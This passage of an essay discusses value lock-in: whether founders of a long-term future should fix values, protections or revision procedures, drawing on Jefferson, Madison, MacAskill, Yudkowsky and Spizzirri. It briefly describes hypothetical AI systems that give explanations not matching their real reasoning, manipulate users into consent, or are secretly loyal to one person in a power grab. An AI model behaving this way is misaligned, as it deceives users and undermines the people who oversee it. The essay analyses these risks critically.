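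Hedonist founders could have the same problem. If engineers found a pleasure ten times greater than any they had thought possible, and the founders kept the maximum score at 1, every other happy life would fall to a tenth of its previous score, even though the people living those lives would be as happy as before.

Other ways of setting the scale can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is the same size on every view, the cautious option is much better. If the scales are adjusted so that values vary equally widely on each view, the two options are nearly equal. If they instead compare the views in pairs and look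 for something each pair agrees on, the ambitious option is much better. Founders who agreed on every fact and probability could therefore still choose different futures.

### Groups that disagree

Now suppose the founders are three groups, each convinced that a different account is right and each controlling a third of the resources. If they fought and each had an equal chance of taking everything, each group could expect 0.4 by its own standards, minus its losses from the war. Dividing the resources peacefully would give each group 0.4 without those losses. Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything.

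The three groups could do better still by all creating all-round lives, which would raise the future's score on hedonism from 0.4 to 0.6, but no group would want to start. If only the hedonists switched, the score would fall to about 0.27, because they would have given up their own blissful minds while the other groups carried on as before. If only the other two groups switched, it would rise to about 0.73, so the hedonists would rather let the others switch without them. Each of the other groups has the same incentives.

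An agreement that nobody could break would solve this. It would be the kind of exchange Ord describes in *Moral Trade*, which leaves both sides thinking the world is a better place. Forethought expects that very advanced AI could make such contracts reliable and much easier to negotiate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that groups whose decisions are correlated might cooperate without a contract, since each could expect the others to make the same choice.

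Trade is easiest when people want different things. Forethought imagines that most people want a common-sense utopia while a minority wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who want to worship different gods would find it harder to trade, although their values look similar, because no act of worship would satisfy both. Hedonists and objective list theorists might also find it hard to trade if the most blissful minds couldn't be wise.

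Bargaining between groups also has a danger that a single uncertain founder would not face. A group that doesn't care about suffering could threaten to create minds that would suffer a great deal unless others handed over their resources. Forethought considers this serious enough that preventing such threats may justify large sacrifices.

### Good futures that look empty

A wonderful future can look nearly worthless when we measure it against the best possible one. In a common-sense utopia, everyone is happy and free, and their lives are far better than most people's lives now, but a value of 0.0001 on this scale makes it sound barely better than extinction.

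Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that futures with very low scores could be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) likewise says that a future could be wonderful compared with today's world and still fall radically short of what was possible. This answers the objection, but it also makes their scale a poor guide to how well the inhabitants are doing. A more useful measure would be how far each person's life is above neutral, which doesn't change when someone discovers that an even better life was possible.

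### Limits on value

People who think common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future might reject the idea that value keeps growing with the size of a civilisation. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if value kept growing this way, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, which seems far too strict a standard.

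Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a limit helps less than it appears to. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably such a tiny part of the total that doubling it would still almost double the value we add. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose good and bad have separate limits of equal size, and common-sense utopia is already more than halfway to the limit on good. A civilisation covering every reachable star would then fail to be mostly great if it contained just one star system's worth of bad things.

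We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes very good futures easier to reach, but it has a strange consequence. A million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equally great happiness would cancel out, leaving a future as bad as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make that future mostly great.

These arguments make it difficult to defend a limit on the total value of a future, although Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that they haven't ruled out every such view. MacAskill has also continued to explore limits, and Forethought notes that total achievable value is limited on the saturation view. The arguments are less relevant to how well one person's life can go. Someone could believe that ten happy galaxies are ten times as good as one and still agree with Hooker that each kind of good adds less to a life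 that already contains a lot of it. If Hooker is right, all-round lives might score much higher than 0.6, at least on the objective list.

### Compromises that satisfy nobody

A compromise might be mediocre on every account. The divided future, which scores 0.4, is not mostly great on any of them. All-round lives are mostly great on all three accounts but not near-best on any, whereas the happiness specification would be near-best if hedonism were true. Founders who cared only about their chance of a near-best future would choose a specialised specification, which gives them a one in three chance, because all-round lives give them no chance.

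Moorhouse and MacAskill have a good answer to this, which is that the thresholds aren't special. On their scale, an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as one from 0.45 to 0.55 or from 0.9 to 1. A future that just misses a threshold is hardly worse than one that just reaches it, so founders shouldn't risk lives worth 0.1 merely for a chance of passing 0.9.

Compromises have less to offer if no life can go well on every account. Forethought accepts that when each view has a very specific best use of resources, a compromise is unlikely to do much better than letting each side keep its own share. A small fraction of the available resources would still give supporters of some views nearly everything they wanted. But if the remaining accounts demanded completely different kinds of life, founders would have to accept that many inhabitants would be badly off, whichever account was right.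 MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to any particular vision today, and would rather leave the choice to people who have had longer to think about it.

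## Would fixing a way of revising do better than fixing values?

Founders who aren't sure what makes a life go well could leave that question to later people and fix only how they settle it. This would probably serve the inhabitants better than detailed goals, because they could correct mistakes that nobody had foreseen. But a faction could take over the method of revision, and a right to revise would do little for people designed never to want a change. To prevent that, founders would still have to fix a few things, such as people's ability to question the order they live under.

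### Jefferson and Madison

The dispute is much older than the idea of lock-in. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a September 1789 letter, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He thought the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not burden it for those who come after. If a man could load his land with endless debts, he could spend several generations' income in his lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson applied the same argument to constitutions and laws.

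He calculated how long a law could last. Using a French table of ages at death, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then, he argued, the majority that made the law has gone, so the law expires, and anyone who still enforces it does so by force, not by right.

The limit depends on how long people live. If people died only in accidents, at the rate Steven Austad estimated, half would be dead after about 4,000 years, so Jefferson's method would let a law stand for that long. If nobody died, Jefferson's method would set no limit, even though people might change their minds about the law and children who had never agreed to it would keep being born.

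Jefferson thought later generations' power to repeal a law was no substitute for having it expire, because factions take over public councils, bribes corrupt representatives, and every proposal meets obstacles. A minority that can block new laws can keep an old one in force for ever, but if the law expires, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it.

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the same obstacles could stop people from renewing a law they wanted. If property laws lapsed, people would struggle violently over what should replace them, and property would lose value as the laws' expiry date approached. A constitution that expired every 19 years might also create factions, lose the respect people give old institutions, and leave the country without a government for a time.

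Madison also thought the living owe something to the dead. They inherit earlier people's improvements as well as the earth itself, and he thought they should carry out those people's wishes for the improvements in return. Jefferson's example was a generation that borrowed money to eat, drink and be merry, while Madison's was one that borrowed to repel an invasion. Each is convincing about his own example. Madison held that the burdens on the living should not exceed the benefits they receive. That limit would let the founders of a very good future demand a great deal. But the inhabitants could not have refused these benefits, and even a generous gift doesn't usually entitle the giver to run the recipient's life.

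Madison thought that people tacitly agree to existing laws if they don't object to them. Without some idea like this, he argued, everyone who came of age would have to agree explicitly to majority rule before a majority could bind them. The idea is reasonable where people can object, but if someone has designed them never to object, their silence is no sign of agreement.

In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, Jefferson repeated that each new majority may change its laws and institutions to suit itself, but he made an exception for "the inherent and unalienable rights of man".

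### What an objector could do

Founders could fix goals, a minimum set of protections like Jefferson's rights, a procedure for revision, or nothing. If a woman born thousands of years later thinks the order she lives under is making people's lives worse, what she can do about it depends on which of these the founders chose.

| What founders fix | What she can do | What she can't do |
|---|---|---|
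| Goals | Argue about the means, and leave if the goals allow it | Change the goals, however many people agree with her |
| A floor of protections | Campaign to change anything the floor doesn't cover | Remove a protection, even a harmful one |
| A procedure for revision | Use the procedure to try to change the goals | Change the procedure, unless it can be used on itself |
| Nothing | Whatever she has the power to do | Rely on any protection, or on her reforms lasting |

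Fixed goals leave her worst off if the founders made a mistake, because an institution loyal to those goals has no reason to treat her objection as evidence against them and might treat it as a fault. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could check its AI systems for signs of doubt about its original principles, then redesign the systems to remove that doubt. They are discussing AI systems, not citizens, but the inhabitants of a fixed order may well be AI systems.

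A floor would protect her while she campaigned, provided it included free speech. However, founders can be wrong about who deserves protection. Jefferson enslaved people, and a floor that fixed the usual 1824 understanding of rights would have excluded them. Founders could reduce this danger by letting later people add protections but not remove them, but a new protection can conflict with an old one. Finnveden and colleagues imagine libertarians who permanently forbid interference with individual freedom. If that ban covered taxes, later people might be unable to guarantee everyone food.

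If the founders fix nothing, no permanent law restricts the woman or anyone who wants to silence her, so her freedom depends on who holds power.

### Leaving a few routes open

Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, loyal AI systems might protect the vote against coups and fraud but carry out whatever the voters decided. Building such an institution might require some of the same techniques as fixing specific values, so founders would have to be careful not to block progress by accident.

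They also point out that founders need not decide everything at once. Founders could first make society stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and commit to particular values only as they became more confident. This avoids a rash decision, but the values may become permanent without anyone noticing. People who object in the third century might be told that it is too early to settle the question, and by the tenth century their descendants might be told that it can no longer be reopened.

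In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea by proposing that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. The period could also depend on how much computation has taken place. This would matter for digital minds, since one that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through 20,000 years between votes held 20 years apart.

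MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements. After five years they began to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. The case is also a partial answer to Madison, because the satellites kept working while the members negotiated. But Intelsat's members were governments that could bargain and leave, whereas most inhabitants of a fixed future would be born into it.

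MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are most useful for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space. But some decisions made under a temporary law have effects that outlast it. If a 20-year rule allowed companies to settle other star systems, and star systems turned out to be easy to defend, the settlers could keep them after the rule expired. If a temporary law permitted the creation of a trillion digital minds, those minds would still exist after it expired. Expiry dates therefore work best when combined with a ban on irreversible steps in the meantime.

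### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have suggested extending such a ban to humanity's largest choices. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes the Global Priorities Institute's description of a long reflection. This would be a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. People would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. In an interview in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill says that people with very different values could share this goal. For instance, hedonists and their opponents might both agree to a long reflection if each side expected to win the argument.

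Ord has suggested that the reflection should last for centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years. Unless people lived far longer than they do now, nearly everyone who took part would die before it ended. For them, the reflection would be the fixed future, and they would need good lives during it, whatever conclusions people eventually reached.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, doubts that people could hold a civilisation still for so long. He argues that small choices in different places tend to go the same way, and within a few decades they often add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Nobody plans most of these changes. A world government would need far more intrusive powers to prevent them for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or an engineered plague.

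Hanson also thinks the reflection might never end. People would grow used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the founders would have fixed a way of life despite trying to avoid fixing anything.

A defender could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. People could then invent new technologies and move between cities, but could not send out self-replicating probes that nobody could catch. This is much less oppressive than the world Hanson describes, although the line is unclear because almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort. An end date would meet his other objection, since supporters of the reflection would then need a consensus to prolong it.

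Reflection might also go badly if people did too little else. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. Someone with a mistaken theory of how to run a city learns a lot by trying to run one. If people only debated for ten thousand years, they might end up accepting the most persuasive ideas even if those ideas were wrong.

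Giving people time may not be enough, either. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and at long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad. They would need a long process to fix these flaws, and it might fail. This is a reason to delay irreversible choices, but the process would also give a great deal of power to whoever decides what counts as a flaw.

### Acting on what people would want

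A machine might be able to work out what people would want after reflection without waiting for them to reflect. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed together for longer. It would act where these imagined wishes strongly agreed, and leave options open where they didn't.

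In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants box B in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would not count the killing among Fred's wishes, because a Fred without the hatred would be horrified by it.

The further these imagined people are from the real ones, the less sure we can be about what they would want. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that it should be easier for them to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop people destroying it. The same caution favours a minimum set of protections over detailed goals.

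Yudkowsky meant the proposal only as a starting point. One of the AI's first tasks would be to work out what people would want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a constitution or nothing. While writing the essay, he decided that even his rules about forbidding and demanding should probably not be part of the starting point. They required a kind of compromise, and such a rule is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise on how to remove it.

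Yudkowsky also wanted people to have a way out if the programmers had made a mistake, so the AI would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against the whole arrangement. But this does little for a woman who objects when the AI doesn't expect that she would still object if she were better informed. Yudkowsky accepts that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, presumably because it could understand Fred far better. That may be true, but Fred would have no way to check.

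*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a random pattern on a grid will eventually die out. Even if enough learning would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, acting on the computer scientist's wishes would not obviously do the hunter-gatherer any good.

It also matters whose wishes the AI starts from. Yudkowsky would start with those of the billions of people now alive. He expected future generations to rethink their decisions, but people born a million years later would initially count only because people today would want them to.

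### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives a general reason for keeping a specification open. He argues that if a specification stops responding to what it governs, it will come to misfit the world, because the system pursuing it changes the world. He is writing about AI systems, but the argument would also apply to an institution that AI systems ran. It goes roughly as follows:

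1. Designers express a value in the concepts of their own time.
2. A powerful system acts on it, and creates situations that have never existed before.
3. Some of these situations split the old concept in two.
4. The specification doesn't settle which half matters, because nobody had needed to separate them.

Suppose designers train an AI system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. It later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its conclusions. Or suppose designers require an AI assistant to get people's consent. The assistant learns that trusting users are easier to help, and therefore becomes so close to its users that they agree to things they would once have refused.

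Spizzirri adds two older problems. Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, and there may be no common scale for weighing values such as liberty and equality. He argues that the known solutions to each of his three problems make the others worse, but concedes that he hasn't proved that every closed specification must fail.

Both of his examples depend on narrow definitions. If the designers had written "don't mislead people" instead of "explain your reasoning clearly", the false explanations would have broken the rule. Courts set aside agreements made under improper influence long before AI assistants existed, so a rule against manipulation could have covered the second example too. A value specification that required an institution to make people's lives go well for them would be even harder to outgrow, because it would apply to any new situation that affected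 anyone's wellbeing.

But general wording leaves the problem to whoever interprets it, and a hedonist might decide that it requires uniform bliss. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) offers some hope. It argues that no explicit list of values can be complete, because people rely on many values they aren't aware of. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and forgot that he also wanted to eat. Language models, however, absorb many of these unstated values from human writing, which helps them identify what is relevant. A model used as the interpreter might take into account, without a rule, that people need food more than gold.

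The interpreter's understanding would still come from the writing of a particular period. If the institution kept consulting an unchanged copy, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest it could, the copy's idea of a good life would be as fixed as a detailed text, but harder for the inhabitants to read and criticise. If the interpreter kept learning from the inhabitants, its understanding could improve, but the specification would no longer be closed. Spizzirri's argument therefore doesn't refute every fixed specification. General wording can avoid a misfit for a long time, but only if the people or machines who interpret it can keep learning.

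His argument is weakest when applied to an order that forbids nearly all change, because such an order would create few new situations. Founders could escape the trap by choosing one, but its inhabitants would be the most likely to run out of interesting things to do.

Spizzirri thinks replacing a specification every few years is not enough, because the system pursues a fixed target between replacements. He distinguishes four ways an AI system can be closed: in its parameters, its objective, the human oversight of it, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. He counts a system as closed if its objective and its concepts are both fixed. By analogy, a society with a permanent voting rule could still be open, as long as voters could change its goals and argue about what words like "harm" and "person" mean. It would become closed if an official with fixed definitions decided which proposals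 reached a vote.

He admits that open systems could develop bad values, but thinks we could manage this by watching how they develop, as psychologists do with children. The comparison is less reassuring for a civilisation, because psychologists have studied many children and know how they usually develop, whereas founders would be watching the first case.

### Drift, capture and a worse lock-in

Openness lets people abandon good values as well as bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues note that if we want humane values or liberal democracy to last, some kinds of stability may be crucial. New technologies can favour some values for reasons unrelated to wellbeing. Farming, for example, led people to live closer together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made them more accepting of it. In an open future, values might likewise spread because they help groups grow or win, while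 the people who hold them become steadily worse off.

Not all unplanned change is harmful. Yudkowsky points out that Black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus within living memory, and suspects that our descendants will be appalled by something that seems normal to us. Founders who had prevented all drift a century earlier would also have prevented desegregation. Moral progress and harmful drift can both look like improvements to the people who have changed, so founders need another way to tell them apart. They could check, for example, whether people changed their minds after open argument or because dissenters had lost their jobs. If everyone who reflected carefully would end up with similar values, as Finnveden and colleagues think possible, drift would matter less, because people could undo it through reflection.

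The wrong people can also gain control of a procedure. MacAskill describes research on how AI could help a small group seize power, for instance through systems that are secretly loyal to one person. Such a system might count the votes. If people could copy digital minds, a faction could also win without cheating by copying its supporters. A thousand supporters who doubled their numbers 20 times would become more than a billion. Founders could prevent this by limiting who may copy themselves or by not giving copies a vote, but either rule would have to last as long as the procedure did.

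Even if openness worked well for a long time, it might end in a worse lock-in than the one the founders rejected. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, the probability would be about 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99.99 per cent after 10,000. Founders who fix nothing would therefore probably leave the decision to someone else, who might be crueller or more careless.

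This is a good argument for fixing a ban on permanent takeovers, but a much weaker one for fixing the founders' own goals, because a later group might know more than they do. The yearly chance of lock-in also need not stay constant, and an institution that protected a fair procedure could make it very small.

### People who would never object

All of these designs rely on somebody eventually objecting. But founders, or a later majority, could create people who never object. These people would renew every law, however free the vote was. Expiry dates would not help, because they make it easier to object only for people who already want to.

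Asking what these people would want if they knew more would not help much either, because designers could shape them to approve even when fully informed. Yudkowsky's AI could instead use the founders' generation as its standard, but then the dead would again rule the living.

Contact with other ways of living is a more promising remedy. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet communist party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. Founders could protect several different societies and guarantee everyone the right to move between them. People designed never to doubt might not move, but others would see how they lived and could argue on their behalf. This would fix the existence of several societies but leave each free to change. It would also limit the founders' ability to protect people, since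 one society might be much worse to live in than the rest.

Founders could also forbid anyone to create people who cannot doubt the order. The ban would leave inhabitants free to reach any conclusion, including that the founders were right, so it would fix much less than specifying the good life would. It would still require judging which influences are acceptable, and small influences add up. If each generation made its children just 1 per cent less likely than itself to question the order, only about 37 per cent of the original tendency would remain after 100 generations.

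Enforcement would be intrusive too, because someone would have to inspect the design of new minds, and perhaps the upbringing of children, for as long as the ban lasted. The inspectors could become the faction that takes over. Spizzirri acknowledges a similar problem but doesn't solve it: the oversight needed to keep a system open might itself become closed.

People could want such a ban for different reasons. A hedonist would value people's ability to object mainly as a way to find and fix unhappiness, and might give it up if everyone were certain to be blissful. Hooker lists autonomy as good for people in itself, so on his view the ban would protect part of their wellbeing even if they never used their freedom to change anything.

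Founders would also have to decide whether later people could repeal the ban. If they could, a single generation might repeal it and create successors who would never restore it. A permanent ban would bind every later generation on at least one point, but it seems better because it takes one choice away from each generation to preserve most of the others for those that follow. Still, some parents would sincerely want their children to have the peace of never doubting, and the founders would have to overrule them for as long as the order lasted.
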